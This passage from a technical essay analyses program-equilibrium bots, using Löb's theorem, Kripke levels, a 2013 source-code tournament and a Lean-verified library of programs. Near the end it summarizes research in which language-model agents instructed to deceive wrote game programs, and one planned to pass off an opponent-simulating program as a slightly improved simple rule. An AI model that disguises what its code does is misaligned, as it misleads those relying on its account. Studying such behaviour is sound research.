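Level 0 has no lower levels, so "PA proves P" is true there for every P, including contradictions. It represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, which PA cannot disprove. PA proves a statement about the match if the statement is true at every level. PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, proves it if it is true from level 1 up, and PA+2 proves it if it is true from level 2 up.

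The programs' actions always stop changing once n is large enough. As n increases, "PA proves P" can change from true to false, but it can't change back, because P is already false at some lower level. Each pair of programs depends on only finitely many such statements, so only finitely many changes are possible. LaVictoire and colleagues note that some PA+n decides the outcome for every pair of programs in their paper, and they wrote a Haskell program that computes such outcomes efficiently.

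*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post that introduces the method, interprets the levels as layers of imagination. The top level is the real game. One level down, one player imagines the other, and on the level below that, the imagined player imagines the first.

Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Modal combat* illustrates the method with a match between DUPOC and a contrary program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates. In this table and the ones below, C means cooperate and D means defect.

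| Level | DUPOC | Contrary program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D |
| 1 | D | D |
| 2 and above | D | C |

At level 0 everything is provable, so DUPOC cooperates and the contrary program defects. At level 1 each program looks at the row above. DUPOC sees a defection and defects. The contrary program sees only cooperation, which counts as a proof, so it defects again. At level 2 DUPOC has defected once, so its cooperation is no longer provable and the contrary program cooperates. DUPOC still can't prove this, because the contrary program defected at levels 0 and 1. DUPOC therefore gets 4 and the contrary program gets 0. (The article's formula for the contrary program's action amounts to "PA does not prove that PA is inconsistent". The article calls the formula false, but it is true, which is why the program cooperates.)

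### Priority orders for two proof searches

Here is a program that looks for a proof of defection before it looks for a proof of cooperation:

```
DefectFirst(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(DefectFirst) = Defect":
        return Defect
    if PA proves "opponent(DefectFirst) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

CooperateFirst applies the same tests in the opposite order and also defects by default. The tables below are not from a published source, but anyone can check them with the three rules above.

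| Level | Two copies of DefectFirst | Two copies of CooperateFirst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, D | C, C |
| 1 | D, D | C, C |
| 2 and above | D, D | C, C |

At level 0 both searches succeed, so each program takes the action assigned to its first test. This makes the same action provable at level 1, and likewise at every higher level. Löb's theorem gives the same result. PA proves that if there is a proof that DefectFirst defects against its copy, DefectFirst finds it and defects, so by the theorem PA proves that it defects. The bounded version of the theorem extends both columns to programs with large proof limits.

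The comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describe an agent that goes through proofs in an unknown order and acts on the first report it finds. Proving what this agent does in every possible order requires assuming that the proof system is consistent, since an inconsistent system could produce different reports in different orders. DefectFirst and CooperateFirst differ only in their order, but two DefectFirst players get 1 each, while two CooperateFirst players get 3 each.

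If one player submits DefectFirst and the other CooperateFirst, they also get 1 each.

| Level | DefectFirst | CooperateFirst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C |
| 1 | C | D |
| 2 and above | D | D |

At level 1 each program copies what the other did at level 0. From level 2 on, each program has both cooperated and defected at earlier levels, so neither action is provable and both programs use their default. Two players who both want these tests therefore have to agree to put cooperation first. If every pass means cooperation, players can choose different orders and still cooperate.

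The extra test in DefectFirst has almost no benefit. If PA is consistent, it never proves both that an opponent cooperates and that the opponent defects, so the first test never changes the decision the second would have made. The first test would help only if PA were inconsistent, in which case DefectFirst would defect against everyone and CooperateFirst would cooperate with everyone. DefectFirst therefore cooperates if the opponent's cooperation is provable and PA is consistent, which is the rule of W, the simplest of the WaitFairBots.

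The default also matters. Changing the last line of CooperateFirst to "return Cooperate" gives a program, Lenient, that DefectFirst exploits. Lenient may still look reasonable, because it cooperates with its copy and defects against DefectBot.

| Level | DefectFirst | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C |
| 1 | C | D |
| 2 and above | D | C |

From level 2 on, neither program can prove anything about the other's action. DefectFirst then defects by default and gets 4, while Lenient cooperates by default and gets 0. Two copies of Lenient therefore aren't in equilibrium.

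Two orders and two defaults make four programs. CooperateFirst with the default "defect" takes the same actions as DUPOC, because its second test and its default both lead to defection. DefectFirst with the default "cooperate" takes the same actions as CUPOD for a similar reason. The next table shows how all four act against each other when proof length is unlimited, with the row program's action first.

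| | CooperateFirst (DUPOC) | DefectFirst (W) | Lenient | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateFirst (DUPOC)** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| **DefectFirst (W)** | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D |
| **Lenient** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| **CUPOD** | C, D | D, D | C, C | D, D |

CooperateFirst scores a total of 11 points against the four programs, while Lenient scores 9, DefectFirst 7 and CUPOD 5. These totals would differ with other sets of opponents. CooperateFirst does at least as well as the other programs against each of these opponents except Lenient, against which DefectFirst gets 4 and CooperateFirst gets 3.

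### A priority order for three actions

Critch and colleagues' open problems include one about a program that tries its tests in priority order. They add a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, "encroach", which is even more tempting and harmful than defecting. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for mutual encroachment. Their program, CDEBot, cooperates if it can prove that both players cooperate. Otherwise, it defects if it can prove that both defect. If both proofs fail, it encroaches.

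The problem is to write a version with limited proof searches that reaches mutual cooperation with DUPOC and mutual defection with EUPOD ("Encroach Unless Proof of Defection"). The researchers explain that the search for mutual defection must somehow depend on the search for mutual cooperation failing, and that it is unclear how to apply the bounded version of Löb's theorem in that case.

The level-by-level method shows that the obvious version fails even without limits. It reaches mutual cooperation with DUPOC, because both cooperate at level 0 and every later level. Against EUPOD, however, CDEBot cooperates at level 0 while EUPOD defects. At level 1, CDEBot therefore can't prove mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and EUPOD can't prove that CDEBot defects. Both encroach from then on and get 0.

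As with DefectFirst and CooperateFirst, the cause is that CDEBot's defection depends on an earlier search failing, and PA cannot prove that the search fails. If EUPOD's search and CDEBot's second search both used PA+1, they would ignore level 0, and both programs would defect. With limits on proof length, a larger limit would have to replace PA+1.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

In the table of four programs, DUPOC defects against CUPOD and CUPOD cooperates, but that result is for unlimited searches. Critch and colleagues left the question open in 2022 for searches that share a limit k, and Duclaux and colleagues showed in November 2026 that the outcome is the same. Their argument, described earlier, requires that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" also work inside the proofs.

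Their proof system therefore treats the two actions alike. It is Peano arithmetic with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, measured in symbols.

The proofs also have to refer to programs. Duclaux and colleagues refer to each program by an expression that reconstructs its code number from the two action constants, so exchanging the constants turns the expression for DUPOC into the expression for CUPOD. If they used the code number itself, as is usual, the exchange would leave it unchanged, and a proof about DUPOC would still be about DUPOC.

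The resulting theorem applies to any program and its mirror image. They always take opposite actions against each other, because swapping cooperate and defect in both programs also swaps them in the outcome.

This also determines the outcome between DefectFirst and Lenient when their searches have limits. Exchanging the actions in DefectFirst's code gives Lenient's code, so the two must take opposite actions. DefectFirst never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and Lenient cooperates for every shared limit k. Like the result for DUPOC and CUPOD, this depends on the symmetry of the proof system. If "cooperate" took more symbols to write than "defect", some proofs might fit within k while the same proofs with the actions exchanged didn't.

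### What proof and simulation can do together

A combined program can reach an outcome that none of its tests would reach alone, as it does against CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. The table pairs CUPOD with DUPOC, with the plain simulator Sim, and with a program that cooperates if either the proof test or the simulation test passes. Each outcome lists CUPOD's action second. A simulation returns what the opponent does, so its result in each row is CUPOD's action in that row. As before, the searches have no limit, and the results are worked out from the definitions.

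| Level | DUPOC, CUPOD | Sim, CUPOD | Proof or simulation, CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, D | D, D | C, D |
| 1 | D, C | D, D | C, C |
| 2 and above | D, C | D, D | C, C |

Sim and CUPOD both defect. If there were a proof that Sim defects, CUPOD would find it and defect, and Sim would copy that. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

DUPOC avoids this. PA cannot prove that DUPOC defects against CUPOD, because that would require proving that DUPOC's search fails. CUPOD therefore finds no proof of defection and cooperates. DUPOC also finds no proof that CUPOD cooperates, since that would require proving that CUPOD's search fails, so DUPOC defects.

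The combination needs both tests to reach mutual cooperation with CUPOD. Its proof test fails, just as DUPOC's does, but the presence of that test prevents CUPOD from proving that the combination defects. CUPOD therefore cooperates, and the simulation test detects this, so the combination cooperates too. A contains both tests, so it also reaches mutual cooperation with CUPOD. A's copy test makes no difference here because it is easy to prove that the two texts differ.

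A gets 3 against CUPOD, more than Sim's 1 but less than DUPOC's 4, so the player who submits A may not be pleased. CUPOD's player benefits more clearly, getting 3 against A instead of 1 against Sim or 0 against DUPOC.

### Proving that a search has failed

These results depend on PA being unable to prove that a search without limits fails. When searches are limited to k characters, every failed search has a proof of failure, because there are only finitely many strings to check. The opponent can find that proof only if it fits within the opponent's own limit.

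Duclaux and colleagues show that when a program's proof search fails, the proof of its resulting action can't always fit within the search's own length limit. Their example, AntiBot, searches for a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot defects against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound system has no such proof, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. If every program whose search fails had a proof of its resulting action within k characters, AntiBot's search would find a proof that it defects, contradicting the fact that the search fails.

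Duclaux and colleagues connect the general question to what they call the bounded consistency problem. For each number n, PA can prove the statement "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of the shortest proof is at least some fixed power of n, such as √n or ∛n. The problem is whether a proof with about n symbols exists, and Duclaux and colleagues say nobody knows.

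An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that some search of length k fails also shows that there is no contradiction much shorter than k. If that proof fits within k symbols, the system can prove its own consistency up to about length k in about k symbols.

The outcomes of several matches depend on whether a particular proof of this kind fits within the limit k. The last two rows of the table are derived here by the same reasoning, and the others come from Duclaux and colleagues. In each match, both programs have the same large k, and simulations have enough time to finish.

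| Match | If the proof doesn't fit | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC, CupodTrollBot | D, C | C, C |
| DUPOC, DBot | D, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot, DUPOC | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot, its copy | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot, CUPOD | D, C | D, D |
| DefectFirst, CooperateFirst | D, D | C, C |
| Proof or simulation, CUPOD | C, C | D, D |

The outcome of CIMCIC against CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues also left open, depends on two such proofs. If CIMCIC finds a proof that its cooperation implies CUPOD's, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, but CUPOD finds a proof that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds its proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

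Duclaux and colleagues report the outcomes in the middle column unless they state otherwise. They call this a convention, and none of their theorems assumes it. Without limits, the original PrudentBot can use PA+1 for its second search, so it cooperates with DUPOC and with a copy of itself, as in the right-hand column. The other matches in the table still end as in the middle column.

In the bottom row, CUPOD defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the combined program defects. Such a proof would have to show that the combined program's proof search fails. If no such proof exists, CUPOD cooperates, the simulation returns "cooperate", and both players get 3. Otherwise, both players get 1.

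The result could also change if CUPOD had a much larger limit than the combined program. CUPOD might then be able to prove that the combined program's search fails, for example by checking every string. If the search fails, the combined program behaves just like Sim, and the Löb argument should again lead to mutual defection. So I don't think A can count on cooperation with CUPOD in practice.

### Vetoes that opponents can handle

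The match between DefectFirst and CooperateFirst shows what a proof-based veto costs. CooperateFirst can cooperate only if it proves that DefectFirst does, which means proving that DefectFirst's search for a proof of defection fails. If the veto came last, nobody would have to prove this, because a proof of cooperation would be enough to make the program cooperate. (This is also why a veto can stop a program from meeting Critch's fairness criterion.)

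Some vetoes are worse, because they make the program defect against everyone. Critch and colleagues define DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" and cooperates otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit on its proof search, DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot, with which Critch and colleagues had expected it to cooperate.

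DIMCID always defects because the if-then statement is true whenever DIMCID defects. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore give a proof of the if-then statement, which would make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The same argument applies to any program that starts with this test, whatever tests come after it. A programmer who put this test first to block exploitation would get a program that behaves like DefectBot but uses more computation.

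A veto based on simulation is easier for opponents to handle. Suppose A first runs the opponent for a limited time and defects at once if the run returns "defect". Let P be the statement "A cooperates with DUPOC". If P has a short enough proof, DUPOC finds it and cooperates. A's simulation of DUPOC then returns "cooperate", so the veto doesn't apply and one of A's later tests passes. P is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate, provided A's time limit covers DUPOC's whole search.

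With a proof-based veto, this argument fails after the step where DUPOC cooperates, because A might still have found a "proof" that DUPOC defects. Only the consistency of the proof system rules that out. A simulation avoids this problem because PA can prove, without assuming its own consistency, that one run of a deterministic program cannot return both "cooperate" and "defect".

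## Combined tests in tournaments and in a machine-checked program library

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a tournament for programs that read each other's source code. Some entrants combined several tests in one program, so the results show how such programs perform against opponents that other people wrote. Duclaux and colleagues later put a few of the entries into a library and used a proof checker to establish how the library's programs act against each other.

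### The 2013 tournament

Each entrant wrote one function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and had 10 seconds to return "C" or "D". If it returned anything else or ran out of time, it scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had defected. Every program played one round against each of the others. A copy test would never have passed, because no program played itself and entrants could not share code.

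Mennen (2013), who organised the tournament, reported in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* that the top three of the 21 entries ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Glass (2026) cites this in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* as a sign of how badly the attempts to analyse source code had failed.

Luck had a large effect because each pair played only one round. The three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter reran the tournament 100 times, the average scores of these three programs differed by only 0.06. The ranking at the top also changed.

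| Entrant | What the program does | Score in the tournament | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperates with CooperateBot, otherwise waits 9 seconds and defects | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Grounded simulation with an extra check | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defects at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Checks the length of the opponent's code, then simulates | 34 | 34.37 |
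| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chooses at random, 50:50 | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Chooses at random, 50:50 | 38 | 32.03 |
| HonoreDB | Defects against programs that cooperate with a defector, otherwise simulates | 23 | 26.43 |

Only one of the three random programs stayed in the top three, so the tournament is weaker evidence against reading code than Glass suggests. It isn't strong evidence for cooperation either, because the two programs with the highest averages almost never cooperated.

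Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBot to try to trick certain other entries. The trick works on the organiser's example of a valid entry, which follows the same rule as TitForTatBot. The example entry runs Quinn's program against a program that always cooperates, gets cooperation as the result, and so cooperates in the real game, where Quinn's program defects. The nine-second wait also makes any opponent that runs Quinn's program twice exceed the time limit, so that opponent gets 0 points instead of the 1 point for mutual defection.

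### Entries with several tests

Selbram's program was a mimic, the entrants' name for a grounded simulator like εGFB. It had a 1% chance of cooperating outright. Selbram added a check that the opponent could reproduce its own source code exactly, as a quine does, to make the program defect against CooperateBots, random programs and anything else that didn't meaningfully simulate its opponents.

This check is a veto, and it was so strict that the program didn't cooperate with anyone in the tournament. Selbram had expected far more mimics and much more mutual cooperation. The program still came second in the reruns because so many entries could be exploited. One commenter looked at the programs that had cooperated with it and found that all but two would always have cooperated with DefectBot too. So the average of 36.15 mostly shows how well DefectBot would have done in this field. Against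 a field of mimics, the same veto would have lost the program many points.

HonoreDB's program also started with a veto. It ran the opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot and defected if the opponent cooperated both times. Otherwise it played as a mimic. HonoreDB had run into bugs and removed parts of the program in a hurry, so its low score is weak evidence about the idea. But two of its matches show how this kind of design can fail.

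In one game, HonoreDB's program cooperated and selbram's defected. HonoreDB suggested an explanation in the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, and selbram confirmed that the program checked whether its opponent could reproduce its own text exactly. The first copy that a quine produces often works like the original but has slightly different text, and only later copies are identical to each other. When HonoreDB's program simulated selbram's, it gave the simulation such a copy of itself. The copy could reproduce itself exactly, so the simulated program cooperated. In the real game, selbram's program received the original text, which failed the check. HonoreDB's simulation was therefore unsound, even though it used the right opponent and a copy of its own code that worked like the original.

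The other match was against Quinn's program. HonoreDB's program had to run the opponent twice for its veto, each run took nine seconds, and HonoreDB's program timed out before it reached its main test.

Another entrant considered a two-part test like PrudentBot's, which requires the opponent to cooperate in return and to defect against DefectBot. The entrant dropped the second requirement, fearing that programs that judge opponents by how they treat CooperateBot would defect in response. The finished program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's command for running code.

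The design closest to A was never entered. A commenter who didn't have time to learn Scheme posted a plan for a program that would start with a copy test, then run the opponent against several versions of DefectBot, then against a mimic, checking the clock between tests. All the tests after the first used other programs as stand-ins.

In a second tournament, held in 2014, eleven programs played an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. One of them, DMRB, first tested whether its opponent ran simulations. If so, it played tit for tat; otherwise, it simulated several moves ahead and chose the highest-scoring sequence. DMRB tied for first place, but its author thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well, since only three opponents didn't simulate.

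### EBot and its stand-ins

EBot, from the library of Duclaux and colleagues, has three tests in a fixed order. None of them runs the opponent against EBot.

```
EBot(opponent):
    if opponent(DefectBot) = Cooperate:
        return Defect
    if opponent(CooperateBot) = Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
    if opponent(MirrorBot) = Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

MirrorBot is the plain simulator Sim under another name.

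EBot is probably Devin Bayer's tournament entry, E, which averaged 28.75 in the reruns and came tenth. Duclaux and colleagues transcribed some of their programs from the tournament, where each entry had a letter, and the other letters seem to match. A commenter complaining about entry O described OBot's rule, and one entrant admitted writing a program that cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, as DBot does.

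The next table follows EBot through five matches. A dash means that EBot had already decided and didn't run the test.

| Opponent | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against MirrorBot | EBot plays | Opponent plays against EBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | – | – | D | C |
| DBot | C | – | – | D | C |
| EBot | D | D | C | C | C |
| TitForTatBot | D | C | – | C | **D** |
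| OBot | D | C | – | C | **D** |

EBot's first test works as intended against CooperateBot and DBot, and earns EBot 4 points from each. The third test makes two copies of EBot cooperate, since they would both fail the second test.

TitForTatBot exploits EBot because each program tests how the other plays against CooperateBot. TitForTatBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so EBot cooperates with TitForTatBot. EBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects against EBot. Both test results are correct, but neither is about how EBot and TitForTatBot play against each other. The veto that lets EBot exploit CooperateBot also makes TitForTatBot defect, a similar problem to the one feared by the entrant who dropped PrudentBot's second requirement.

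Removing the veto would make TitForTatBot cooperate. OBot would still defect, because it also requires its opponents to cooperate with DefectBot. EBot would still cooperate with OBot because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot.

EBot therefore cooperates with its copy, but the two are not in equilibrium, because either player could switch to TitForTatBot or OBot and get 4 instead of 3. The two cooperation tests would have to run opponent(EBot) to be sound.

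Stand-ins such as CooperateBot and DefectBot answer immediately, so a trial run against them doesn't start a chain of simulations, which may be why several entrants chose them. A trial run against MirrorBot can loop, and EBot avoids this only because it leaves that test until last. If the MirrorBot test came first, each copy of EBot would run the other against MirrorBot, and that run would begin by running MirrorBot against itself, which loops.

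A stand-in can also be good enough if no opponent treats it differently from the program doing the testing. Glass held a tournament of nine strategies written in English. In each round, one player decided whether to share a sum of money or take it all, and a language model worked out what that player's strategy implied. A strategy called Chivalry, which came third, used TitForTatBot's rule and treated each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional sharer. The two strategies that took from Chivalry also took from the unconditional sharer, so the test correctly predicted what they would do to Chivalry. The winner, Mirror, shared if the opponent would share with Mirror itself.

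### Equilibria in the library

The library has eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot, EBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. Running the proof searches would take far too long, so Duclaux and colleagues instead proved what each program does. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the results. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code over about two months. A larger version of the library has twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with a copy of itself. The proofs settle 69 of these pairs. The other nine depend on the bounded consistency problem, and two of them are in the smaller library.

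The study's payoffs are all 1 lower than the ones used here, which makes no difference to the equilibria. The figures below are converted.

With the outcomes known, Duclaux and colleagues could list every equilibrium in which the players choose from these eight programs, including those where they pick one at random. There are infinitely many, but all are mixtures of 21 "extreme" equilibria, which fall into three groups.

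| Group | Extreme equilibria | Example, with both players choosing alike | Chance of mutual cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | DUPOC | 1 | 3 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 | 11/18 | 2.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot | 0 | 1 |

DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chooses it with probability at least 1/9. Its presence makes switching to DefectBot less profitable. For example, suppose the opponent chooses CooperateBot with probability x and DUPOC otherwise. DefectBot gets 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against DUPOC, for an average of 1 + 3x. This exceeds the mutual cooperation payoff of 3 when x is above 2/3, so DUPOC's probability must be at least 1/3 in this mix.

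Adding TitForTatBot, which also defects against DefectBot, lets DUPOC's probability fall further, but OBot limits how far. When CooperateBot has probability 2/3, TitForTatBot 2/9 and DUPOC 1/9, OBot gets 3, 4 and 1 from them respectively, which averages exactly 3. DUPOC's probability therefore cannot fall lower in this mixture.

EBot appears only in the partly cooperative equilibrium, where EBot, OBot and CooperateBot limit one another. EBot exploits CooperateBot, OBot exploits EBot, and CooperateBot cooperates with OBot.

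Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and all 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, and in 955 it shared the population with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. EBot and OBot, the two programs with more than one test, died out every time.

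This is a good result for DUPOC, but it depends somewhat on the choice of programs. Adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. DupocTrollBot defects against DUPOC but cooperates with DefectBot, so it helps DefectBot at DUPOC's expense. Adding CIMCIC and its mirror image as well brought the figure back to 100%. With the original eight programs, the figure is 95.9% if the proofs in the two undecided pairs fit within the limit.

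In another experiment, programs had only partial information about their opponents. Each received a list of possible opponents with probabilities and cooperated if the total probability of those it would cooperate with was high enough. In one version, when the required total was 0.5, full cooperation became possible once the information removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. When the required total was 0.8, the information had to remove 48%, and programs that required certainty cooperated only if the information identified the opponent exactly.

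### How A would do in the library

The library has no program like A, so the results for A in this table are derived here from the definitions, not taken from the study. They assume that both programs have the same large proof limit and that A's simulations have enough time to finish. Each outcome lists the action of DUPOC or A first.

| Opponent | DUPOC's outcome | A's outcome | DUPOC's payoff | A's payoff |
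|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D | 1 | 1 |
| TitForTatBot | C, C | C, C | 3 | 3 |
| DBot | D, C | C, C | 4 | 3 |
| OBot | D, D | D, D | 1 | 1 |
| EBot | D, C | C, C | 4 | 3 |
| DUPOC | C, C | C, C | 3 | 3 |
| CUPOD | D, C | C, C | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **23** | **20** |

A's simulation test accounts for all three differences. As with CupodTrollBot, it detects cooperation that DUPOC doesn't prove. Each time, A gets one point less than DUPOC, while the opponent (DBot, EBot or CUPOD) gets 3 points instead of 0. Together, the eight opponents get 20 points against A and 11 against DUPOC.

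By the same count, TitForTatBot scores 21, OBot 19, and EBot 15. TitForTatBot outscores A because it exploits DBot and EBot, even though OBot exploits it. These totals weight every opponent equally, so they are weak evidence of which program would do best against a different set of opponents.

Three pairs in the table depend on the bounded consistency problem:

- **DUPOC with DBot and with EBot.** If a proof that the opponent cooperates fits within k characters, DUPOC finds it and both programs cooperate. DUPOC then loses one point per opponent, so its total could be as low as 21.
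- **A with CUPOD.** If a proof that A defects fits within CUPOD's limit, both programs defect and A's total falls to 18.

A's outcomes with DBot and EBot don't depend on the problem, because A only has to run these programs. DUPOC's outcome with CUPOD follows from the symmetry argument. So DUPOC stays ahead by one to five points, whichever proofs fit.

The assumption about simulation time is demanding. To decide what to do against A, DBot runs A against DefectBot, and A goes through its whole proof search before it defects. A's simulation of DBot therefore has to last that long. With a much shorter limit, A would probably act just like DUPOC against all eight opponents and also score 23.

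A protects itself from exploitation, but its extra cooperation also rewards programs that exploit others. Two players who both submit A are still in equilibrium, but suppose the opponent chooses CooperateBot with probability x and A otherwise. DBot gets 4 from CooperateBot and 3 from A, an average of 3 + x, so it does better than cooperating programs whenever x is above 0. DUPOC gives DBot nothing, so it can share an equilibrium with CooperateBot, while A on its own cannot. If the proofs about DBot and EBot fit, DUPOC loses this advantage too.

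### Programs written by language models

Few of the people who wrote the tournament entries had the time or the knowledge of Scheme to do it well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs instead. In their main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs that could read each other's code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The agents then saw the results and rewrote their programs, and each run had ten such cycles.

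The researchers measured how much each program used its opponent's code, but did not count how many programs combined cooperation tests. Use of the opponent's code was highest in the first cycle and then dropped sharply. The agents found that variants of tit for tat were simple and hard to exploit, so they stopped analysing code and relied on the history of play. A can't do this because it plays a one-shot game, which has no history.

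Some agents had instructions to cooperate where possible, some to deceive where useful, and some only to maximise their score. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In simulated populations of the three types, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that only maximised their score took over.

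A smaller experiment did require combined tests. The model DeepSeek-V3 had to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, using both rough checks of the opponent's text and the history of play. The prompt included suggestions to count words like "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE", look at the length of the code, and fall back on a rule such as tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive. In ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

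Unlike CwC, these programs managed to cooperate without sharing code, but both players had the same instructions and nobody tried to exploit them. Counting words is an unsound test because an opponent can put any words in its code. The last-placed program in the 2013 tournament used a similar word search, and it cooperated with selbram's program because that program's code contained the word "quine". One of the deceptive agents in the coin game planned something similar on purpose. It wrote a program that simulated the opponent's next move and intended to present the program as a slightly improved version of a simple rule.

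A language model could also serve as a test by reading the opponent's code and predicting what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs for the iterated game and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tried, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and random programs were harder to predict than deterministic ones. Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes. Even a perfect answer would describe only how the program treats CooperateBot, which TitForTatBot already finds out from a single run.
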